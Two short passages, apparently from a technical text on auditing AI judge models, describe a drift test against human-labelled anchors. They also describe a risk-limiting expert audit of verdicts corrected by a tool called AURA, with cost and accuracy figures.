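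The drift test would have to start from the opposite hypothesis, that the judge has changed by more than the evaluator can tolerate, and approve the judge only on strong evidence against it. A full count would be cheap because people have already labelled the anchors. At the prices in *Who Drifted*, scoring all 200 again would cost about 31 cents. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same item, this would settle whether its average gap had changed on those anchors, though the judge might still have changed on other kinds of item. A full count of the product's quality would be much more expensive because people would have to label all the recent output.

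An evaluator could run AURA before an audit, seal the corrected verdicts, and then have experts check a fresh random sample of them. The comparisons that AURA selected for human review can't serve as that sample, because it selected them for being uncertain. The risk limit would hold even if AURA had made the verdicts worse, and if it had improved them, the experts would have less to read. In the running example, with errors that cancel out, raising a judge's accuracy from 53.7 to 77.7 percent would cut the average weighted comparison audit from about 3,720 readings to about 2,590.
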